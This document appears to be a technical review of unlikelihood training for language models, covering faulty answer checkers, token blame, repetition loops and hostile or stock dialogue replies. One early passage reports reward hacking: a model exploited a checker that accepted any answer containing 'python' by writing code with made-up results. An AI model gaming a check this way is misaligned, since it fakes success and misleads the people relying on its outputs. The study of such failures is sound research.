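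*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based answer checkers mostly reject correct answers, while unit tests for code and language-model judges more often accept wrong ones. One language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers but also rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If 2% of outputs were bad, 92% of the negatives picked by a judge with those error rates would be good outputs.

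A checker's accuracy can also change as the model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A checker's error rate measured before training may therefore be misleading by the end of training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added deliberate mistakes to an exact arithmetic checker to study how checker errors affect reinforcement learning. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. So did rejecting correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, because the model learned to avoid the mark. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

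An unlikelihood penalty doesn't reward outputs for passing the check, so it shouldn't cause that kind of collapse unless the program also uses accepted outputs as good examples. It is more vulnerable to wrong rejections than reinforcement learning is, because in reinforcement learning a model that avoids the rejected format still earns rewards for correct answers in other formats. The penalty alone doesn't steer the model towards correct answers, so the likelihood term has to do that.

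### Removing good outputs from the negatives

One remedy is to repeat the check and use only clear results. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a model judge each of its own answers several times. An answer is labelled "correct" or "incorrect" if the share of verdicts for that label reaches a threshold, and the program discards the rest. With a threshold of 80% and ten verdicts, an answer becomes a negative only if at least eight verdicts are "incorrect". For a model with 4 billion parameters, the labels became more accurate as the threshold rose.

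Repeating a check can filter out random errors, but many errors aren't random. If a check rejected 5% of good outputs at random, it would reject the same good output three times in a row only once in 8,000 cases. But a checker that doesn't recognise 0.5 as equal to 1/2 will reject the answer every time.

A different check is more likely to catch such errors, and it needs to examine only the outputs that the original check flagged, which in the example above means 67 instead of 1,000. If both checks have the same error rates and err independently, about 16 bad outputs and 2.5 good ones remain as negatives, so the share of good outputs among them falls from 73% to 13%. If the new check repeats half of the wrong rejections, the share falls only to 60%.

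It is hard to get independent judgments from similar models. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, used as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. They also report that Xu and colleagues' small model for rechecking rejected answers raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%.

The program can also keep uncertain negatives but penalise them less, by multiplying the loss by the estimated probability that the output is bad. This helps only if the check gives lower probabilities to the good outputs it wrongly flags. If it gives an average probability of 0.9 to the 18 bad outputs and 0.3 to the 49 good ones, good outputs account for 48% of the total weight instead of 73%. A study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which models were trained on their own majority answers, provides some evidence for weighting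 over discarding. Weighting the votes with an unreliable checker improved results on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using the same checker to discard answers made results worse.

*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) instead uses the confidence of the model that generated the output. For a wrong answer with $T$ tokens, whose probabilities have a geometric mean of $\bar p$, it sets the reward to

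$$-\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{\bar p}{\gamma-\bar p}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $\gamma = 1$, the fraction is the odds of $\bar p$, so this reward penalty fades on improbable answers, as the unlikelihood loss does on improbable tokens. However, this weighting doesn't protect against a faulty check. If the check wrongly rejects an answer that the model was confident in, which is often a correct one, the penalty is especially large.

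### Which tokens to blame

If the check can determine exactly whether a prefix still has a valid completion, the program can blame the first token that rules one out. The tokens before it could still have led to a valid output, and penalising the tokens after it adds little because they follow a prefix that the model should no longer produce.

In many tasks, the failure appears long after the mistake. For example, a sign error in the second line of a maths solution can lead to a wrong final answer even if every later step follows correctly. Penalising only the final answer doesn't discourage the sign error, while penalising every token also discourages the correct steps.

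*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) looks for correct steps inside failed solutions. After an error, a step counts as incorrect if it builds on the error, and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a new approach. Two models judge every step, and a step counts as correct only if both approve. This helps avoid crediting bad steps, but it also mislabels more good ones. If each judge independently rejects 5% of good steps, the rule labels almost 10% of them as incorrect. For unlikelihood training, it would be safer to penalise a step only when both judges reject it. At the same error rate, that would penalise 0.25% of good steps, although it would also miss more bad ones.

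He et al. assign blame to a span of tokens, about 33 on average. Their program finds a passage that appears at least three times and penalises part of the third occurrence. It doesn't penalise the earlier occurrences, because solutions sometimes repeat a line for good reason. It also exempts the tokens that end an output, so that the penalty doesn't make the model less likely to stop.

Within a span, the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on the most predictable tokens. Suppose the model starts a repetition with a token of probability 0.4 and continues it with 32 tokens of probability 0.98 each. The push on the first token's logit is −0.4, and the pushes on the others add up to about −31. Most of the push therefore falls on the tokens that continue the repetition rather than on the one that started it.

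#### Letting the model find its own weak points

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, assign blame without a check or reference answers. The current model solves a maths problem and then writes a prompt that would encourage careless reasoning about it. Two frozen copies of the starting model compute the probability of each token in the solution, one with the careless prompt and one without. The weight of the penalty on a token is the amount by which the careless prompt raises its probability:

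$$G_t = \max\bigl(0,\; p_{\text{careless}}(y_t) - p_{\text{plain}}(y_t)\bigr)$$

A token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7 gets a weight of 0.4, and a comma with a probability of 0.99 in both cases gets zero. Almost every solution contains some tokens with a positive weight, so the method needs only one solution per problem, while the reinforcement-learning methods the researchers compared it with generate eight.

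They also replace the unlikelihood loss with $G_t/(2-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the current model's probability for the token. This loss pushes the logit down by

$$G_t\,\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{(2-p_t)^2}$$

Without the weight, the push on a token with probability 0.99 is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary unlikelihood loss. The change protects near-certain tokens, such as punctuation, when the weights are slightly wrong.

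The loss includes the term $\alpha\,p_{\text{plain}}\log(p_{\text{plain}}/p_t)$ to keep the model close to its starting point. Since $p_{\text{plain}}$ is fixed, this term amounts to a likelihood loss on the generated tokens, weighted by the starting model's probabilities. It replaces good examples in the training loop. With the term, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose by 2.3 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training of the 4-billion-parameter model broke down after about 120 steps when the term was left out.

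The evidence that the weights identify reasoning errors is weaker. Tokens that reflect only style still received on average 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as tokens that matter to the solution. An irrelevant Wikipedia article also worked nearly as well as the careless prompt. The method may just penalise tokens that become more likely whenever something distracts the model. Careless prompts based on old solutions from the starting model worked less well than those based on new solutions, which also favours on-policy examples.

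### Negatives made from correct examples

Two earlier studies altered correct examples in ways that determined in advance which tokens would be wrong, so training needed neither sampling nor a separate check.

#### Translation into the wrong language

*Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (Zan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studies models that translate between many languages. A tag in the input specifies the output language. Most of the models were trained only on translations into and out of English, so when translating from Chinese to French, for example, they often produced text in the wrong language, usually English.

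To make a negative example, the researchers took a correct translation and replaced its target-language tag with a random third language's tag. This guarantees that the translation is in the wrong language for its tag, as when a German translation is tagged as French. They applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the mistagged translation and the likelihood loss to the original, correctly tagged example.

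The table shows averages over 40 language directions in four datasets. BLEU measures how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human reference, and higher is better. For the first three datasets, the "before" models had received the same amount of additional ordinary training.

| Dataset | Wrong language, before | Wrong language, after | BLEU, before | BLEU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
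| IWSLT-4 | 19.2% | 2.5% | 11.9 | 15.9 |
| OPUS-100 | 93.7% | 14.6% | 3.9 | 15.0 |
| WMT-5 | 62.2% | 2.2% | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| TED | 23.2% | 8.4% | 6.2 | 7.5 |

Translation into and out of English barely changed. For WMT-5, the extra training took 0.8 GPU hours, compared with about 276 for the original model. An automatic language detector produced the wrong-language figures. It also classified 4.9% of the human references in OPUS-100 as the wrong language, so some of the remaining 14.6% may be measurement error.

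In a longer run on OPUS-100, BLEU peaked after about 2,000 steps and declined after 3,000, but stayed above its starting level. Zan and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the penalty. Penalizing every token may have contributed, since correct French and German translations often share names, numbers and punctuation.

#### Negated sentences

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. BERT often gave the same answer to "The capital of Cuba is [blank]" and "The capital of Cuba is not [blank]".

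The researchers wrote grammatical rules that turn Wikipedia sentences into their negations. A native speaker reviewed 100 results and judged 94 to be correct. A negated sentence isn't necessarily false, since "He did not advocate improvements" may be true of someone. The researchers therefore gave BERT the original sentence followed by the negated one with a word blanked out. After "Humans have a rational soul", for example, "soul" can't complete "Humans do not have a rational [blank]". They applied the unlikelihood loss only to that word.

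To protect BERT's other abilities, they used distillation, which trains a model to match another model's probabilities. In half of the paired examples, the second sentence was an exact copy of the original, and the loss penalised any departure from the probabilities BERT had given before this training. They did the same with ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

They then tested the model on factual statements and their negations. These are averages over four sets of questions:

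| Model | Right answer to the plain statement | Same answer despite "not" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| Distillation only | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Distillation and unlikelihood, without the original sentence | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Distillation and unlikelihood, with the original sentence | 17.3% | 3.9% |

The penalty helped only when the original sentence made clear that the blamed word was wrong. Distillation kept accuracy on plain statements steady. But the test counts any other answer to a negated statement as a success, even an odd one like saying that the writer Charles Nodier did not die in "vain".

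The improvement carried over to a small dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy on examples with negation rose from 65.5% to 74.5%. On two much larger datasets it rose by less than two points, possibly because the additional training erased what the model had learned about negation.

The method also failed to transfer to a larger version of BERT. With the same learning rate, its error rate on negated statements rose from 9.2% to 9.5%. A learning rate ten times higher reduced the error rate to 7.7%, but accuracy on plain statements fell from 19.4% to 15.7%, despite the distillation.

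## Repetition in encyclopedia text

A program can detect repetition without labels or reference answers, because it only has to check whether a run of words has appeared before. Welleck and colleagues first tested unlikelihood training on this problem. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages with greedy search. One passage described a song with lyrics in several languages. The model alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" a few times, then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. Other continuations repeated a sentence ("We're going to crash") or a template, such as a list of dates on which a basketball player "was named" to a team.

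Most repetition is harmless. In real articles, 49% of words had already occurred in the preceding 128 words, compared with 62% of the model's top predictions. The penalty therefore has to remove the excess without preventing necessary repetition.

### Two lists of negative candidates

The researchers applied the unlikelihood loss in two ways. The token-level version uses article text. At each position, the negative candidates are all the earlier words of the passage except the correct next word:

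$$C_t = \{x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\} \setminus \{x_t\}$$

In "the dog chased the cat", the penalized candidates at "cat" are "the", "dog" and "chased". At the second "the", they are only "dog" and "chased", because "the" is the correct next word. Common words appear in almost every candidate list, so the penalty also counteracts the model's overuse of them.

The sequence-level version uses the model's own continuations. It penalises every token in any n-gram (a run of $n$ consecutive tokens) that repeats an earlier one in the same continuation. If the model writes "We're going to crash" twice, the penalty covers only the second sentence.

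### The experiment

The researchers trained two versions of a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They trained one with the likelihood loss and the other with the token-level unlikelihood loss added, for up to 150,000 updates each, then fine-tuned both for 1,500 more. About half of these fine-tuning updates applied the sequence-level penalty to 100-token continuations that the model generated by greedy search from 50-token prefixes. The rest used the same loss as the original training.

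The main measure was the share of repeated 4-grams in a continuation:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of different 4-grams}}{\text{total number of 4-grams}}$$

A continuation of 100 tokens contains 97 4-grams, so a score of .442 means that about 43 of them repeat earlier ones. These are the results on the test articles:

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy search | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Perplexity |
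|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| Both | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | .006 | |

Most of the improvement came from the short sequence-level stage, which didn't raise perplexity when used alone. Together, the two penalties raised perplexity by 4% and increased the number of different words in beam-search continuations from 9,500 to 19,100, close to the 19,800 in human text.

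The paper reports a 97% reduction in repetition, but that figure compares beam search after training (.013) with greedy search before it (.442). With greedy search in both cases, the reduction is 87%.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model. On the validation articles, sequence-level training cut its share of repeated 4-grams from .506 to .042. Fine-tuning with likelihood alone reduced it only to .460, so the ordinary updates mixed into the fine-tuning can't explain the drop. Perplexity improved less with the penalty, falling from 20.75 to 18.49, compared with 15.82 for likelihood alone.

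### What readers preferred

The researchers then showed people a prefix with two continuations and asked which was more natural. The table shows how often people chose the full method, which combines both penalties and uses beam search. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Full method compared with | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 82%* | – |
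| Token-level unlikelihood, beam search | 75%* | – |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood, beam search | 59% | – |
| Likelihood, nucleus sampling | 59% | 83%* |
| Likelihood, beam blocking | 60% | 74%* |

Beam blocking is a form of constrained decoding that stops the decoder from repeating any 4-gram. The model trained with only the sequence-level penalty won 71% of comparisons against the likelihood model with beam search, a significant result. The model trained with only the token-level penalty won 57%, which was not significant.

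The 82% is less impressive than it looks because the likelihood model repeats itself most with beam search. The comparisons with nucleus sampling and beam blocking matter more, since a developer could use either without retraining the model. In those comparisons, the full method's lead was significant only among the experts, who were other language researchers. They made a limited number of judgments and didn't know which model had written which text.

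Screening the crowdworkers may also have favored the method. To qualify, they had to choose a human text over a repetitive one from the likelihood model in two test questions, and 61% got at least one wrong. This removed careless workers but would also have removed people who didn't mind repetition.

### Penalising tokens at random

In an appendix, the researchers replaced the check for repeated n-grams with chance. They penalised a random 10% or 90% of the tokens in each generated continuation, starting from the likelihood model. These figures are for the validation articles:

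| Penalised tokens | Repeated 4-grams, greedy search | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Different words, greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .429 | .495 | 10,600 |
| Random 10% | .253 | .274 | 9,900 |
| Random 90% | .434 | .231 | 5,300 |
| Repeated n-grams | .130 | .018 | 12,700 |

With greedy search, penalizing a random 10% of tokens achieved 59% of the reduction that the real check did, likely for two reasons. The continuations were so repetitive that a random token often belonged to a loop. The penalty also has the most effect on probable tokens, which are common inside a loop, so it acted mostly on tokens in loops.

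This suggests that much of the benefit came from penalising the model's overconfident text in general. The check still cut repetition further and increased the variety of words, whereas random penalties reduced that variety. Penalising 90% of tokens also lowers the probability of most words that could end a loop, which may be why it didn't help greedy search, although the researchers did not explain this result. Random penalties would probably do much less for a constraint that the model rarely breaks, since few of the penalised tokens would be violations.

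### Is likelihood training to blame?

Repetition arises when likelihood training is combined with a decoder that looks for the most probable text. Welleck and colleagues concluded that the likelihood objective is itself a primary cause, because changing it reduced repetition. But a successful remedy doesn't establish the cause, and changing the decoder also worked in their experiments. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 reduced the likelihood model's share of repeated 4-grams from .442 to .015 without any retraining.

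#### Loops that reinforce themselves

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, used the same kind of model to study what keeps a loop going. They gave the model up to 100 copies of a sentence and measured the probability of each token in the next copy. A single copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, and further copies raised it more. This happened even with strings of random words. Unlikelihood training reduced repetition but didn't remove this effect.

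Their remedy, called DITTO, trains on sentences that a program has repeated until they fill the model's input. Let $p_n$ be the probability of a token in the $n$-th copy. The loss is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - |p_n - \lambda\,p_{n-1}|\bigr)$$

where training treats $p_{n-1}$ as fixed. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when each copy's tokens are half as probable as those in the copy before. This is an unlikelihood loss with a moving target instead of zero.

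Xu and colleagues compared the methods using greedy search. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human texts overall, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 0.34 | 25.68 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 0.57 | 26.98 |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.48 | 25.95 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 0.77 | 24.33 |

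The full unlikelihood method produced the least repetitive text, but its continuations often had little to do with the prefix. Readers preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons, even though it contained almost three times as many repeated 4-grams. A low repetition score is therefore a poor guide to quality. With nucleus sampling, the training method hardly affected MAUVE scores, which ranged from 0.93 to 0.96. Likelihood training alone scored 0.94.

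#### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, call the likelihood explanation "superficial" and attribute repetition to the training data. They split training texts into six groups by how repetitive they were and trained a GPT-2 model on each group. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text.

They then trained a model with the ordinary likelihood loss while hiding many repeated word sequences from its attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier words. The rate of repeated 4-grams fell from 32.64% to 2.14%, compared with 22.88% for token-level unlikelihood training. This is strong evidence that likelihood training doesn't have to produce loops.

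The comparison doesn't show that the data alone are responsible for the repetition, though. Only 0.28% of the 4-grams in the human text were repeats, and the original model's rate was more than 100 times higher. Hiding the repetitions also raised perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26, a much larger increase than Welleck and colleagues reported for their method. The comparison also left out sequence-level unlikelihood training, which produced most of their improvement.

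Li and colleagues also found why models learn to copy. When they hid earlier mentions of words tied to a text's subject, the model became noticeably worse at predicting the next mention, but hiding earlier uses of grammatical words made no difference. An article about a crater has to keep using the word "crater", and a penalty on repeating any earlier word discourages this. That may be one reason text from the full unlikelihood method drifted off topic.

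#### Imperfect learning

Newer evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a high-school maths competition. They counted a response as a loop if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy search, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned to copy the larger one perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely, so the repetition in its training data can't explain the difference.

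Their explanation is that some steps are harder to learn than others. Suppose that in the training text, the correct next step comes next 70% of the time and a return to an earlier point comes next 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four other possible steps, likelihood training spreads the 70% evenly, giving each of the five 14%. Going back is then the most probable choice at 30%, so greedy search goes back every time.

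A small transformer trained on an artificial path-finding task with these probabilities did loop. With greedy search, it found the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Open models also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones, with rates of 51% and 13% for OpenThinker3-1.5B.

This account partly supports Welleck and colleagues' claim that the likelihood loss is at fault, because that loss rewards a model for spreading probability over the candidates when it can't tell them apart. But the loss causes looping only in combination with imperfect learning, since a model that had learned the task fully would not loop.

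The same experiments also give some support to the data theory. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a looping one, the probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

The design of the network, or details of its training, may also affect how often a model repeats itself. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Each run started with two random tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, given only the last two. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever in 43% of runs, and GPT-Neo-125M did so in 5%. Both are transformers, so neither the data nor the basic architecture explains the gap. But adding nine tokens of context substantially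 changed such results, so they may not carry over to ordinary prompts.

These studies suggest that repetition has several causes. Models learn to copy because copying helps them predict real text, gaps in what they have learned make them assign too much probability to a repeated step, and a decoder that favours the most probable option turns this into a loop. Each remedy interrupts a different part of this process.

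### Loops in current models

Repetition remains a practical problem in 2026, especially for small models and long outputs. *Jais 3* (November 2026), which covers six Arabic-focused models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, reports an average loop rate of 13.8% after fine-tuning on example responses. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. Its prompts set no topic, which makes loops more likely than in normal use.

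There is less evidence on the leading closed models. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, got stuck repeating itself in the programming tool Cursor, but describes such cases as uncommon.

#### Training against the first repeated token

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes a remedy for repetition that is similar to unlikelihood training. A program generates answers to hard maths and coding problems and looks for a passage that occurs at least four times in a row. It marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected and selects up to 20 other probable tokens at that position as preferred. Training raises the preferred tokens' logits relative to the rejected token's and discourages changes to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary.

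The sequence-level unlikelihood loss mostly penalizes tokens that continue a loop, while the newer method targets the token that starts it. The newer method also determines which tokens should gain probability.

For an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, the loop rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. For Qwen3.5-4B with greedy search, it fell from 22.9% to 1%. Scores on other tests also improved, because the models reached an answer more often. In *Jais 3*, the same type of training cut the average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%.

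The main risk is again penalising useful words. The most common token at the start of a loop was "the", followed by ordinary connecting words such as "So", "Alternatively" and "But". Suppressing these words too much makes reasoning worse, so the program limits how often each one appears as a rejected token. Training for too long also created new loops.

Liquid AI doesn't report a comparison with the unlikelihood loss, so it isn't clear how much the more precise targeting adds. The original loss is still used, as in the 2026 work by He and colleagues on repeated passages in maths solutions.

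#### Penalties during generation

Sampling does not always prevent repetition, because nucleus sampling can lock a model into a loop. With a threshold of 0.9, a token whose probability reaches 0.9 becomes the only one the decoder can choose. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) fed repeated passages to eleven open models. After up to 200 copies, 71% to 100% of the passages were locked this way, depending on the model and the type of passage. Plain sampling locked none of them, since it never removes the other tokens.

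A fixed penalty on words that have already occurred only raises the probability at which the model locks into a loop. Subtracting 2 from the loop token's logit, for example, raises this threshold from 0.9 to about 0.985, and the token's probability before the penalty can exceed that in a long loop.

A popular alternative called DRY uses a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the repeated text. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. These characters are common in structured data, so loops there can go unpenalized. Of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 167 contained loops despite DRY. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions, which reduced the number of outputs with loops to 34.

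DRY also lowered accuracy on two maths benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since solutions often need to repeat an expression exactly. Replacing DRY's length-based penalty with the new one avoided this loss, and only one of the 1,800 outputs reached the length limit. However, outputs under the new penalty contained fewer new items on list-writing tasks.

#### Repetition in other words

Checks for repeated n-grams miss loops in which the wording changes. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reduced exact repetition by editing individual neurons, but on hard factual questions, models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often kept correcting themselves until they ran out of space. One spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode, writing "I am looping" as it did so. The edit could stop the model from repeating a wrong title but not give it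 the right one.

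## Contradictory, hostile and stock replies in dialogue

A program can find a repeated phrase by comparing words, but it can't tell that way whether a reply is hostile or contradicts something said earlier. Two studies from 2019 extended penalties on bad outputs to rules about meaning. He and Glass wrote lists of hostile sentences and trained dialogue models to avoid them. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, by Li, Roller and colleagues, used pairs of sentences, some of them labelled as contradictory. Both studies also penalised replies or words that were harmless in themselves but came up too often.

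### Hostile replies

He and Glass trained three small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained one on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, one on telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, and one on film dialogue from OpenSubtitles. The models almost never produced the hostile sentences with greedy search, so the researchers concentrated on sampling.

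The researchers wrote 500 hostile sentences for training, such as "you are stupid", and 500 for testing, such as "you are so stupid". For each sentence, a program searched for an input that would make the model give that sentence a high probability. On Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, a sentence counted as a hit if every word in it was more probable than the model's average for words in real replies. For the Ubuntu model, that average is about 1.7%. Few sentences met this standard on Switchboard, so there only the sentence's average had to exceed the threshold. A hit is therefore about as probable per word as a real reply, but sampling may still produce it only rarely.

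When the program found a hit, training lowered the log probability of the hostile sentence after that input, then made an ordinary likelihood update on a real exchange. It repeated both steps until the sentence no longer counted as a hit. The program went through the list 20 times, searching for new inputs each time. The likelihood updates kept the rest of the model's behaviour stable, which minimising $\log p$ alone would not have done.

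In a further experiment, another network wrote up to four paraphrases of each training sentence. The table shows the share of sentences that were hits.

| Dataset | Sentences used in training | Hits, training list | Hits, new sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | None | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.49 |
| | 500 | 0% | 2% | 60.42 |
| | 2,500, with paraphrases | 0.04% | 0% | 62.11 |
| Switchboard | None | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.81 |
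| | 500 | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.91 |
| | 2,500, with paraphrases | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.51 |
| OpenSubtitles | None | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.81 |
| | 500 | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.90 |
| | 2,500, with paraphrases | 4.8% | 6% | 74.07 |

Paraphrases mattered most on Switchboard, where the original 500 sentences only halved the hit rate for new sentences, while the longer list cut it by 90%.

Perplexity rose only slightly except on OpenSubtitles, where it rose by 10% with the original list. Film dialogue contains many hostile lines, so the likelihood updates were probably raising the probability of such lines while the penalty lowered it. Some of the variation may be noise, since perplexity on OpenSubtitles fell to 68.77 with a list of 1,000 sentences. Ordinary replies changed little. More than 90% of the ten best replies from beam search were the same before and after training.

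Many of the inputs the search found were unnatural, so He and Glass ran a stricter version that accepted only inputs about as probable as real ones. Before training, this restriction more than halved the hit rates on Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles and cut them by roughly a quarter on Switchboard. On new Ubuntu sentences, the stricter search's hit rate fell from 5.2% to 1.4% after training, and to zero with paraphrases.

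These results show that the penalty generalises to rewordings. They are weaker evidence about hostility in general, because the new sentences were close variants of the trained ones. The researchers also measured success with the search program they had used in training. A longer search finds slightly more hits, so a rate of 0% doesn't prove that no input would produce a hit.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to small transformers. It uses reinforcement learning instead of the likelihood updates, along with a second model trained to find bad outputs.

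#### Exempting ordinary words

Most words in a hostile sentence are harmless. A penalty on every token of "i hate you" also lowers the probability of "i" and "you", which appear in many of the hostile sentences and in most conversations. This side effect, described earlier, was worst when the likelihood updates had a low weight.

He and Glass exempted seven tokens from the penalty: "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the end-of-sentence token. In "i hate you", the program therefore penalises only "hate".

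The exemption is crude. He and Glass note that in "i shall take my revenge", the penalty should ideally fall only on "take my revenge". The exemption reduced the effect on other words, but almost every word of the hostile sentences still lost some probability. The search could also trigger "no one will help you", which consists entirely of ordinary words. Even with "you" exempt, the program penalises "help", a useful word in technical support. The penalty applies only after "no one will", which limits the damage, but the update also affects similar prefixes.

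### Stock replies

Dialogue models of this period often answered "i don't know" or "i'm sorry" whatever the other person said. Neither reply is wrong in itself, so checking replies one at a time cannot catch the problem. He and Glass therefore counted how often the model gave each reply. During training, they had the model answer real inputs by greedy search and penalised any reply whose share of the replies in the last 200 batches exceeded a threshold.

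They compared this with a decoding method based on maximum mutual information. That method leaves the dialogue model unchanged and uses a separate language model to lower the scores of generic replies. The table shows how often each model gave its most common reply.

| | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 1.1% | 10.0% | 0.47% |
| Likelihood training | 4.4% | 37.4% | 20% |
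| Mutual-information decoding | 4.5% | 23% | 3.6% |
| Penalty, higher threshold | 1.2% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Penalty, lower threshold | 1.3% | 9.8% | 0.6% |

The lower threshold, 1% for Switchboard and 0.1% for Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, brought all three models close to the human rate. Perplexity rose by 1% on Ubuntu, 4% on Switchboard and 7% on OpenSubtitles. The decoding method produced a wider range of phrases on Switchboard and OpenSubtitles, but many of its settings gave ungrammatical replies, and good settings for one dataset didn't work on another.

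He and Glass kept a tenth of the penalty on the end-of-sentence token because removing the penalty entirely led to extremely short replies. This probably happened because every other token in a stock reply then lost probability and the end token gained it.

More varied replies weren't always more relevant. Given a Switchboard remark about long-haired pets, the original model generated "i don't know" and the retrained model generated "i've been in a very very good shape".

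Four people compared 300 pairs of replies from each dataset. They preferred the retrained model to the original by 36.4% to 18.3% on Switchboard and 21.3% to 14.0% on Ubuntu; the rest were ties. On OpenSubtitles the result was 22.6% to 19.0%, or about 68 pairs to 57. That difference could easily be due to chance, although He and Glass report a significant lead on all three datasets.

Newer models have different stock habits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists 13 penalties used in training a model for counselling conversations, including penalties for inflated praise, such as calling an ordinary remark "powerful", and for asking two or more questions at once. Counting identical replies wouldn't reveal either habit, because the wording changes each time.

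### Weighted penalties for copying and word choice

Li and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss itself and added a weight $\beta(c)$ for each negative candidate:

$$-\sum_t \sum_{c \in C_t} \beta(c)\,\log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and any background text. The researchers adapted this loss to four problems by changing the text, the candidates and the weights.

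| Problem | Text | Negative candidates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model's own reply | Tokens in any n-gram that already occurs in $x$ | 1 |
| Repetition | The model's own reply | Tokens in any n-gram that already occurs in the reply | 1 |
| Overused words | The model's own reply | Every token | Depends on the overuse |
| Contradiction | A reply labelled as contradictory | Every token | 1 |

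Their model was a transformer trained on 2.2 billion examples from Reddit and then fine-tuned for each task.

#### Copying and repetition

On Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations that draw on encyclopedia passages, 44.1% of the n-grams in the model's replies came from the conversation or the passage, compared with 16.0% for people. The copying penalty reduced this to 22.9%, but it raised the share of n-grams that repeated earlier ones within the same reply from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalizing both copying and repetition lowered repetition to 0.9%, but copying was 31.3%, which undid part of the earlier improvement.

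Repetition was much worse on ELI5, a dataset of long answers to questions. The repetition penalty cut it from 61.7% to 5.5%, and people judged the new answers significantly better.

Copying is harder to penalise well because a good reply may need the facts in the passage. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, penalise only one token from the passage at each position, the one to which the model gives the highest probability, and only if it isn't the correct next token. The weight depends on that probability:

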